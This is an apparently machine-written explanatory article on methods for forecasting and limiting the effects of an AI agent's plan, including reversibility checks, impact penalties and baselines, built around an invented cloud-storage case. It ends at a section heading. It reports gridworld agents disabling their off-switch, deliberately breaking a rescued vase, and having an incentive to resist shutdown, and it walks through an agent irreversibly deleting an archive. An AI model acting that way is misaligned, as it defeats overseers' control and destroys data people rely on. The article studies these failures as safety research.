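# Predicting and bounding the effects of an AI agent's plan before it runs

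## Plans, effects and the checks that come before execution

An AI *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools are outside software, such as a command line, a database, a mail server or the control panel of a cloud provider. Each request the agent makes to a tool, such as deleting a file or sending a message, is a *tool call*. Some calls make changes that cannot be undone, so researchers in machine learning, planning and software engineering have developed methods for judging an agent's intended actions before it takes them. These methods forecast the effects of a plan, sort its actions by whether they can be undone, limit the worst the agent could do, and hold back risky steps until a person approves them or they satisfy a rule.

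### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the language model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

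A *plan* is the sequence of actions an agent intends to take. The agent may revise it in response to later observations, and Codex has a tool solely for updating the plan midway. A reviewer who reads the plan at the start may therefore see different steps from the ones the agent eventually takes.

The agent sees its surroundings only through what its tools return. *State* means everything about the environment that affects what an action will do next, and an *observation* is whatever comes back to the agent. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on simulating such environments, writes one step as (s′, o′) ~ P(· | s, a), meaning that when the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns an observation o′. The state can change without the observation showing it, as when a command deletes a file but returns nothing informative. *Revisable by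 Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) notes that an operator trying to repair a mistake can always cut the agent's context, the text it has accumulated, back to an earlier point, but this restores nothing in the outside world.

### A plan to cut a storage bill

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its bill for cloud storage. The case is invented, but the storage behaves as Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents its own. A *volume* is a virtual disk that a customer attaches to a virtual machine, and a *snapshot* is a saved copy of a volume at one moment. The agent proposes five steps:

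1. List all volumes and their status.
2. Take a snapshot of one volume that it judges unused, because no machine is using it.
3. Delete the volume.
4. Delete the snapshot.
5. Email the volume's owner to report the saving.

The volume holds the finance department's archive, and an accountant attaches it to a machine four times a year.

Each step has a decent justification. Listing changes nothing, and a snapshot only adds a copy. For step 3, AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026) warns that the data is gone after deletion and suggests storing a snapshot first, which the agent has done. The page also tells the user to verify that the volume is "available", which it is, though this means only that the volume isn't attached to any machine. Step 4 looks just as harmless, because AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* notes that deleting a snapshot has no effect on the volume, and deleting it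 saves money. The email is a courtesy to the people who receive it.

After step 4, no copy of the archive exists. Either deletion alone would have left one, so whichever comes second destroys the data. A reviewer who looks at one request at a time could reasonably approve all five. The reviewer also cannot use the expected saving to tell a good deletion from a bad one. When a customer deletes a snapshot, AWS removes only the data that no other snapshot references, and the customer keeps paying for the rest. The deletion therefore saves money only to the extent that it removes the last saved copy of some data.

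Whether the loss is permanent depends on a setting that isn't in the plan. AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin* describes retention rules that let a customer restore deleted items for a period chosen in advance, and AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced that this protection had been extended to volumes. A company with such a rule could recover the archive during that period, but it would keep paying the normal rate for the volume and would start saving money only when the period ended.

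Judging steps in isolation is a general problem. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a paper on agent safety over many turns, notes that individually plausible actions can combine into unsafe outcomes. Effects may also appear late. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that changed the operating system's version of Python while setting up a project. The project's code ran, but package managers and services that relied on the old version broke, and repair could mean reinstalling the system. In the storage plan, the effect might not appear for three months, until the accountant next looks for the archive.

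A plan also has a point of commitment, after which it is too late to ask a question. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in long tasks, compares two agents making a group booking while the group, the payment method and the date are still unclear. Both gather information, but the safe one stops and asks before it books. The storage agent writes to the owner at step 5, which is after the point of commitment, so the answer can no longer change anything.

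### Probability, size and reversibility

The European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Whether anyone can undo the harm is a separate question. An operator can switch a shop's payment system back on at any time, yet an hour without it may do more harm than permanently losing an old log file. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats stakes, reversibility and what an agent's design enables it to do as separate factors. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also separate reversibility from severity and from authorization, because permission to make a call does not establish that someone can repair a mistake. In the storage plan, the probability that finance needs the archive and the harm from losing it stay the same throughout,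 but step 4 changes whether anyone can recover it.

A *reversible action* is one after which the agent or its operator can restore the earlier state by means they actually have. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the party responsible can already write that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

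An agent can undo the deletion of a volume as long as a snapshot of the volume exists and the agent's account has permission to create volumes from it. If the agent then deletes the snapshot, it can't undo that step, because no record of the data remains.

A *compensable action* is one that nobody can undo exactly but someone can offset at a known cost, for example by refunding a payment or cancelling a ticket for a fee. Sources disagree about which actions qualify. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Partnership on AI lists sending communications as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi do the same for content meant for outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The disagreement is about whether the thing to restore is the mailbox or the reader's knowledge.

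A *side effect* is a change the plan causes that is not part of its goal. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a method for testing agents that use tools, gives one yes-or-no value for completing the authorized task and another for proposing or carrying out a forbidden side effect. If a rule forbade destroying archives, the storage agent would get a yes on both, because it lowered the bill and destroyed the archive. A single score for task completion would count the run as a success.

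An action's *impact* is how much it changes what is true or still possible, compared with a *baseline* state. The choice of baseline can determine whether the impact is large or small. If the company had already scheduled the archive for destruction next week, the agent's plan has a large impact compared with the state before the plan started, but almost none compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Formal work on impact measures what is "still possible" by which states the agent can still reach.

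### From proposal to recovery

Methods for judging a plan fit into eight stages, some before execution and some after it. Few real systems have all eight stages.

| Stage | Question | In the storage plan |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | What does the agent intend to do, and in what order? | Five steps, listed before any of them runs |
| Forecast | What will each step change, at once and later? | After step 4 no copy of the archive exists |
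| Classify | Can someone undo the change with the means at hand? | Step 3: yes, while the snapshot exists. Step 4: no |
| Limit | If the forecast is wrong, what is the worst that could happen? | The agent's account may delete every volume the company has |
| Approve | Does a person or rule with the authority to decide accept the step? | The owner answers before step 3 |
| Execute | Is the state still the one that the approval assumed? | Nobody has attached the volume since step 1 |
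| Compare | Did the result match the forecast? | The snapshot is complete and its files open |
| Recover | How does the operator get back, and what would that erase? | Rebuild the volume from the snapshot, before step 4 |

Forecasting usually relies on a *world model*, a model that predicts the next state or observation from the history and a proposed action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the environment's next observation from the interaction so far and the agent's current action. Feeding each prediction back in as if it had happened produces what *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls a multi-step rollout. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a prediction reaches. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, count the action under review as the first step. By that count,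 a forecaster reviewing step 2 of the storage plan needs a horizon of three to predict the loss.

A world model can correctly predict what an agent will observe after an action and still miss the effects that matter. According to AWS's *DeleteVolume* documentation, a volume may remain in the "deleting" state for several minutes after the call. A model could predict that status perfectly without predicting the loss of an archive stored on the volume. The call's "DryRun" option only checks whether the caller has the required permissions and does not simulate the deletion. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that errors can accumulate over the imagined steps of longer forecasts, and that a system searching for the best action may favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

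A *predictive guardrail* is a safety check that forecasts an action's consequences and uses the forecast to advise on the action or block it. Chen and colleagues contrast it with a reactive guardrail, which looks only at the current state and the proposed action. In their system, a language model describes the immediate change an action would make and its longer-run effect on the task, then lists the safety policies that these outcomes would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score, and an action may run if its score is at or below a set threshold. If no candidate passes, the agent receives an explanation and revises both the action and the plan. Zhao and colleagues distinguish designs in which the agent reads the forecast and may ignore it from designs in which the forecast can stop the action.

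Accuracy is a poor measure of such a check. *Risk recall* is the share of harmful cases that a predictor flags. If four plans in a hundred destroy data, a predictor that labels every plan safe is 96% accurate but has a risk recall of zero. Zhao and colleagues found that models with fairly strong accuracy on recorded agent runs still missed many of the risky actions.

The *gate* is the rule that lets a proposed action run, blocks it, or sends it for approval. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate with these three outcomes. It scores a sequence of actions from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, so a single irreversible call brings the whole sequence to zero. This scoring suits the storage plan, provided the gate receives steps 3 and 4 together or has a record at step 4 that the volume is gone.

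Limiting an agent's access does not require predicting what it will do. An agent's *reach* is everything it could change with the access it holds, whatever it intends. The storage agent intends to delete one volume, but its reach may be the whole account. Withdrawing its permission to delete snapshots would have saved the archive, even if nobody had foreseen the danger. However, a limit may not apply to every tool an agent uses. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox (a restricted area that confines what commands can touch) applies to the built-in command-line tool, while tools from other providers have to enforce their own restrictions.

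If the result of an action differs from the forecast, that is a reason to stop, because the later steps depend on the same assumptions about the environment. *Rollback*, which returns a system to an earlier saved state after an action, can itself do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files after a later edit to a different paragraph, they lost that edit in all four test files.

### What each kind of evidence can show

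Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with a revised instruction, no algorithm can satisfy the revised instruction in full. The proof covers every agent that meets its assumptions, however capable. But the result follows directly from their definition of "irreversible", so it doesn't help determine whether deleting a particular snapshot is irreversible, and someone has to look up the retention rule to find out.

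Controlled tests can isolate a cause. Zhao and colleagues gave the same models no forecast, an advisory forecast or a forecast that could block actions, and compared what the agents did in two test environments. Applying the results to a company's own systems requires assuming that the differences carry over. What a test can show also depends on its measure. Kang and colleagues scored simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks by how well the agent completed them, and caution that this score does not directly measure prevented harm.

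An audit of software can cover hundreds of tools, but its labels are judgements. The classifier that Waghmare and Sufi tested passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules. The checks therefore show only that the program follows its labels, which may still be wrong. Recovery experiments test the labels by running an action and trying to undo it. One failure refutes a claim that an action is always reversible, but no number of successes on hand-picked cases can show how often recovery works elsewhere.

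Studies of reviewers measure whether people notice the harmful step, which no software test can do. Their value depends heavily on how they are run. In Waghmare and Sufi's review of tool labels, one of the two authors rated 148 tools, and for 139 of them he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The paper rightly does not describe this as independent agreement. People who know they are being studied may also read more carefully than they would after dozens of approval requests on an ordinary day.

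Accident records show that a failure happens outside the laboratory and how it happens. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because hardly anyone counts the plans that ran without harm or were stopped by a gate. They also miss losses that nobody has noticed yet. The loss of the storage company's archive would be recorded only after the accountant went looking for the archive, and only if the company chose to report the loss.

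## Formal measures of reversibility and impact

The storage plan destroyed an archive because nobody checked, before the second deletion, which states the company could still return to. Researchers in two fields have developed definitions that let a program make this kind of check. Those from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, classify an action as reversible or irreversible. Those from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, score the size of an action's impact. Both rely on a description of what each action does, so the accuracy of their results depends on the accuracy of that description.

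### Reversibility in classical planning

In classical planning, a state is a list of variables with one value each, and an action consists of preconditions and effects. The preconditions are the values that must hold before the agent can take the action. The effects are the values that the action sets, and every other variable stays as it was. A reduced version of the storage account needs only two variables (whether the volume is live or deleted, and whether a snapshot exists) and four actions:

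| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Volume live, no snapshot | Snapshot exists |
| Delete | Volume live | Volume deleted |
| Restore | Volume deleted, snapshot exists | Volume live |
| Remove snapshot | Snapshot exists | No snapshot |

An action is reversible in a particular state if, after the agent takes it there, some sequence of actions leads back to exactly that state. In the table, Delete is reversible only when a snapshot exists, because Restore can then reverse it.

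An action that is reversible in one state may not be reversible in others. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, call an action universally reversible if it can be undone after being taken in any state that allows it. They call it uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions, a *reverse plan*, undoes it in all the states under consideration. Their example is a truck on one-way roads that lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. After driving from A to B, the truck can undo the move by returning to A through C, whatever it is carrying. If a truck may only enter an unoccupied location, this route works only when C is free, so no single reverse plan works in every state.

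Chrpa and colleagues prove a simple test for this strongest kind of reversibility, assuming that every variable has at least two possible values and that the action changes only variables mentioned in its own preconditions. An action has a reverse plan that works everywhere if and only if some reverse plan involves only variables in the action's preconditions. If a reverse plan depends on or changes any other variable, there is a starting state where the action is still possible but that variable has a different value, and the reverse plan either cannot run or leaves the variable altered.

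Delete fails this test because its preconditions don't mention the snapshot, but Restore's do. Remove snapshot fails too, since the agent can take a fresh snapshot only while the volume is live. Each action is possible in two states but reversible in only one, so labeling the tool either "reversible" or "irreversible" is wrong in one of the two states. The theorem also suggests a fix, which is to replace Delete with a version that runs only if a snapshot exists. Restore then undoes it in every state where it can run. The company can make this change without predicting what the agent will do.

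Checking every state can be too strict, because some combinations of values never occur. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues) gives the example of a robot bartender that puts a glass down. Picking the glass up undoes this, except from an impossible starting state in which the glass was both in the robot's hand and on the table. The paper therefore distinguishes between actions that can be undone when taken in any reachable state and those that can be undone when taken in any state at all. Its method tests the stricter property, but users can exclude impossible states by adding known facts about the environment, such as that a glass is never in two places.

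Undoing an action may also require checking the current state first. In another of their examples, a satellite switches off an instrument. Switching it on again erases its calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target, recalibrate the instrument and then return to its original direction. The manoeuvres depend on which way the satellite was pointing, so the undo plan contains a branch for each direction.

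### Returning to a state that is good enough

Attempts to restore a system's exact earlier state often fail because of details that don't matter. NICTA, an Australian research centre, notes in slides from 2013 that starting a virtual machine does not reverse stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different network address or resource identifier. An administrator who wants to undo a change in the number of web servers can ignore their creation times, but a new network address could break other programs that rely on the old one. Someone therefore has to specify which properties must be restored before a planner can check whether an action is reversible.

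Daum and colleagues define a looser standard. An action is *rectifiable* if the agent can always reach a state where everything that was true before the action is true again, even if other things have also become true. In one standard planning problem, rewinding a film is rectifiable but not undoable, because no action un-rewinds the film but the agent can reset the counter that rewinding disturbed. The standard assumes that extra true facts never do harm. This holds in planning problems where no goal or precondition requires something to be false, but an extra snapshot would not be harmless to a company with a legal duty to erase data.

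Cloud administration was an early application. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) start from the accidental deletion of a virtual disk, which closely resembles the storage case. They model the effects of each available operation and use a planner to check which operations an administrator can undo and which properties make the others irreversible. The administrator gets a warning before using an irreversible operation. If an undo is possible, the planner generates the sequence of calls that carries it out. For operations that fail the check, the NICTA slides propose a substitute whose changes take effect only after a separate "commit" command.

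The same action can also have different outcomes. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call an action *weakly reversible* if there is a chance of undoing whatever it does, and *strongly reversible* if undoing it is guaranteed. In their example, an agent airs a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window may put things back, but it may also break the glass, which no action can repair, so opening the window is only weakly reversible. If the agent can shut the door first and then close the window without a draught, the undo is certain, at least when the door was closed to begin with. A recovery procedure that usually works provides only weak reversibility, which is not enough for an operator about to delete the only live copy of something.

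### How hard the check is

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that deciding whether an action is reversible is about as hard as finding a plan with no limit on its length. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the length of the input. Every known method for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case, and a planning problem with thirty yes-or-no variables already has more than a billion states.

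The proof turns any planning problem into a question about reversibility. Given a puzzle, it adds a blank state, a start action that leads from the blank state to the opening position, and an end action that leads from any solved position back to the blank state. The start action is reversible exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to check reversibility would also be a fast way to solve puzzles. The problem remains hard when the length of the reverse plan is limited. Morak and colleagues found that checking for short reverse plans is harder than looking for a short plan, and the check may have to find a way back to many different starting states.

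Richer descriptions make matters worse:

- If actions have uncertain outcomes, Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, prove that weak reversibility stays PSPACE-complete, while strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so that no method can avoid exponential time in the worst case.
- If actions have parameters, as in "delete volume X", Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a workshop paper from July 2026, prove that no algorithm can decide the general question, because the condition describing the relevant states may be any sentence of first-order logic. With a fixed list of objects, the question becomes decidable but may need exponential memory.
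- A single reverse plan that works for all objects and all states is easier to check for. The same paper shows that this case is no harder with parameters than without them. Unloading a package undoes loading it, whichever truck and package are involved.

These are worst-case results. Daum and colleagues report that existing planners could often answer the question on standard test problems and in a cloud management application, although some domains were too large for them. The check is trivial for an account with two variables. Writing a correct model is harder, since a planner will return a definite but wrong answer if its model omits the snapshot variable.

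### Relative reachability

A yes-or-no answer does not separate the loss of one file from the loss of a whole account. A flat ban on irreversible actions would also stop useful work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only the vase was avoidable. Instead of a ban, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

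reward for the task − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

Their measure of deviation builds on a number for how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting there by the best route. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 and a state two steps away 0.81. *Relative reachability* is then the average loss over all states:

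d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In this formula, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y. Because of the "max", a state that is easier to reach from s than from s′ contributes zero, so gains in reachability don't offset losses.

The storage account has four states: live, live with snapshot, deleted with snapshot, and deleted without. Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to a live volume without a snapshot. Without a discount, all four states are reachable from the baseline. After a deletion without a snapshot, only the current state is reachable, so the agent has lost three states out of four and the score is 0.75. After a snapshot followed by a deletion, all four states are still reachable and the score is 0. A discount of 0.9 per step gives these reachabilities:

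| State to reach | From live (baseline) | From deleted with snapshot | From deleted without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Live with snapshot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Deleted with snapshot | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted without | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Average loss against baseline** | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.6775 |

The scores are now about 0.68 and 0.05. The second score reflects a small penalty for delay, because getting back to a live volume without a snapshot takes two steps (restore, then remove the snapshot). Adding a discount makes the measure penalize reversible changes that take time to undo, rather than only irreversible ones.

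An older alternative, which Krakovna and colleagues call the unreachability measure, penalizes the agent based only on whether it can return to the baseline state. They show its weakness in a *gridworld*, a small grid of squares on which an agent moves. A box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner, while pushing it to the right leaves it movable. Neither push is exactly reversible, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. The unreachability measure therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shortcut under every baseline they tried. Relative reachability penalizes wedging the box more because doing so makes more states unreachable, and with this measure the agent learned the safe route.

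The score becomes less sensitive to size as losses grow, though. In an account with many independent volumes, each with the same four states, irrecoverably deleting one volume removes three quarters of all the combined states, for an undiscounted score of 0.75. Deleting a second adds only 0.19, for a total of about 0.94, and deleting the hundredth adds practically nothing because the score is already almost exactly 1. The formula also counts every state equally, so deleting a volume of test data scores the same as deleting the finance archive. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, but the weights would have to contain much of the knowledge that the measure was meant to do without.

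### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose *attainable utility preservation*, which treats the future as a set of goals that someone might later want the agent to pursue, rather than as a list of states, as reachability does. They start from the problem that designers often specify a goal wrongly and correct it afterwards, and that the correction is useless if the agent has already broken what the correct goal requires. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has told it which one that is.

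The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The method compares this value with the value of doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

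The agent's reward becomes the task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the scale is necessary because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, and doubling them all would otherwise double the penalty.

The storage account can illustrate this with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the volume live, with a discount of 0.9. Doing nothing to a live volume is worth 10. Deleting it without a snapshot leaves only the current step's reward of 1, so the penalty divided by the scale is 0.9. With a snapshot in place, deletion is worth 9.1, because the agent could restore the volume after missing one step, and the ratio is 0.09. Removing the snapshot afterwards reduces the value from 8.1 to 0, so the ratio is 1 and this last deletion receives the full penalty of λ. If λ is 0.67, the main value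 in the tests, and the task gives a reward of 1 for the saving, an agent with no other way to earn that reward would still destroy the archive.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task, and the researchers recorded a penalty of 2, hidden from the agent, if it caused the side effect. An ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in the crate, person and off-switch worlds. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five.

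These tests used random auxiliary goals, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve many others. The inference is reasonable for a grid with a handful of objects, where a wedged crate or the end of an episode affects almost any goal. But in a company's cloud account, a random goal is unlikely to involve one particular archive. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small sample of auxiliary goals with some relevance to the task would make an agent cautious when it can observe only part of its environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) report in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a critical review of such penalties, that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later extended the method to more complex environments.

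The tests also show that the choice between reachability and utility matters less than the choice of baseline and whether the penalty counts only losses or changes in both directions. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed in the off-switch and vase worlds. When Turner and colleagues gave their own method the same settings one at a time, it failed in the same two worlds. Counting only losses made the agent disable its off-switch, because staying on increases what it can achieve and gains carried no penalty. Counting changes in both directions removed that incentive but also penalized improvements. The vase failure came from the baseline.

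### Three baselines and the incentives they create

*Low impact artificial intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed comparing the world with how it would be if nobody had ever switched the agent on. Later researchers replaced this comparison with ones that are easier to compute, and gridworld tests exposed a different bad incentive in each.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Incentive it can create |
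|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | Interference: preventing changes that other people or natural processes cause |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing since it began | Offsetting: undoing the result of its own task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | Neglect: no benefit from cleaning up after an earlier action |

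Krakovna and colleagues tested agents for interference in a sushi restaurant environment. A dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be reached again, so agents with the starting-state baseline removed the dish under both relative reachability and attainable utility. In the storage account, the same incentive would lead an agent to cancel the company's scheduled destruction of old records.

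The inaction baseline avoids this problem, because the customer eats the dish in the comparison state too. It fails when the task is to prevent something. If the agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt, it saves a vase that would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The surviving vase is penalized as a deviation at every later step, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Relative reachability without a discount did not have this flaw, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

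With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for each action once, when it acts, and gains nothing by later returning to the comparison state. This suits the storage plan well because whichever deletion destroys the last copy receives the score, even though each step is compared only with doing nothing at that point. Under undiscounted relative reachability, taking the snapshot scores 0, deleting the volume scores 0, and deleting the snapshot scores 0.75. If the agent deletes the snapshot before the volume, deleting the snapshot scores 0 and deleting the volume scores 0.75.

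A drawback of the stepwise baseline is that it gives the agent no reason to offset, or undo, the effects of its earlier actions. Lindner and colleagues use an example from a 2020 paper by Krakovna and others, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind may then knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce it. Offsetting is desirable here but not in the conveyor belt example because, they argue, the open door is only a means to the task, whereas the intact vase on the belt is its purpose.

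The 2020 paper proposed allowing all offsetting and giving the agent a continuing reward for as long as the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also make the agent ignore later side effects. They add that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal diagram of the environment to let the agent reverse anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, but they leave the problem open for tasks without a single goal state.

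Doing nothing may be dangerous. An agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that if the crash is the comparison state, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an agent that runs a company's nightly backups does nothing, the data is left unprotected. The usual solution is to replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as staying in the lane, but somebody has to design that policy for every task.

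### Effects that arrive late

A comparison made immediately after an action misses later effects. Turner and colleagues work through the off-switch world, where the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, staying on forever has a value of 250 at their discount of 0.996. An agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second, so doing nothing appears to have a value of 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although the true difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The version of their method that used only this one-step comparison failed the off-switch test.

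The remedy is to simulate several steps ahead, which is called a rollout. The program compares a future in which the agent acts now and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures only at the point nine steps into the episode. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later moments, with nearer ones counting for more, so that no effect is missed because it comes just after a cut-off.

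The weighting can greatly change the score. Suppose the agent deletes the archive without a snapshot, but a retention rule keeps it recoverable for 30 days. An immediate comparison gives a score of 0, because every state is still reachable. If each step is a day and the rollout has a discount of 0.99, the score is about 0.55 (ignoring the extra states that the countdown would add). With a discount of 0.9, the score for the same permanent loss is about 0.03.

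Rollouts usually assume that the agent does nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent could then never plan to jump, because in the simulation it does nothing to prepare for landing. A storage agent that moves data by copying it, checking the copy and deleting the original could have the same problem at any intermediate step. Simulating what the agent actually intends to do would solve this, but the penalty would then depend on correctly forecasting the agent's own later behaviour.

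### Which changes are harmful, and how much they should cost

An impact score measures the size of a change, and a large change may be harmless. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent will prefer releasing a small amount of toxic waste to releasing a larger amount of oxygen. Raising the penalty eventually makes the agent shut the plant down, but no penalty level makes it prefer the oxygen. Auxiliary goals can add information about harm, for instance a goal that becomes harder to achieve if the river is poisoned. But choosing these goals well requires designers to specify what people value, which was the original difficulty.

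A related problem arises in environments where small causes have large effects. If the agent's every movement slightly alters next month's weather, each action leads to a world that differs from the baseline in countless details. An agent that predicts those details accurately will receive a large penalty for anything it does, so better forecasting makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world in coarse terms, as when a sales forecaster models total demand instead of each customer. They also proposed comparing the probability of an event, such as a storm, with and without the agent's action, instead of comparing single histories. Lindner and colleagues considered this promising in 2021 but knew of no method that had put it into practice.

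The designer must also choose the weight of the penalty, β or λ. One approach is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of good values can be very narrow. Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who lowers the value in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

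The published gridworld results don't resolve this. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty in each environment, picking the value with the highest average performance. Their performance score included whether the agent had broken the vase or taken the sushi, information the agent never received. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but an operator who doesn't know in advance which side effects to look for can't calculate such a score to tune β.

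### Dependence on a model, and attempts to learn one

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues regard as impractical beyond gridworlds. They also gave their program a perfect simulator to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation requires less, because an agent can learn the value of each auxiliary goal from experience. The version that Turner and colleagues trained without a model of the environment succeeded in four of the five gridworlds and failed in the off-switch one, where the harm comes later. The versions that could look ahead had perfect models of the environment.

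Several methods try to learn reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues describe one family in which the agent trains a second policy only to return to its starting state. The agent then refuses any action after which this "reset" policy would be unlikely to succeed. These methods have the same faults as the starting-state baseline, including the incentive to interfere. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues proposed learning an *arrow of time* instead. Lindner and colleagues explain that irreversible actions tend to leave an environment more disordered, so a learned direction from order to disorder can indicate which changes are hard to reverse. The storage account shows a limit of this idea, because deleting an archive makes the account look tidier.

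Krakovna and colleagues' agent began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, then added routes between states as it observed moves. Such an agent's errors depend on its data. A storage agent that has never seen a restore will treat every deletion as permanent, which makes it too cautious. If its description of the state leaves out snapshots, it can make the opposite error. After watching administrators restore many deleted volumes, it will conclude that deletion is usually reversible, and it won't be able to tell those volumes from one with no copy left. To correct this by trial and error, it would have to delete some last copies, so the trials would have to run in a test account with data that nobody needs.

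## What theory says cannot be predicted

Researchers who tried to describe the effects of actions in logic ran into three problems, all concerning what a description leaves out. Computer scientists had already proved that no procedure can work out what every possible program will do. Forecasts of particular plans are still possible, but they become less reliable as plans get longer and depend more on hidden facts, chance or other people.

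### What a description of an action leaves out

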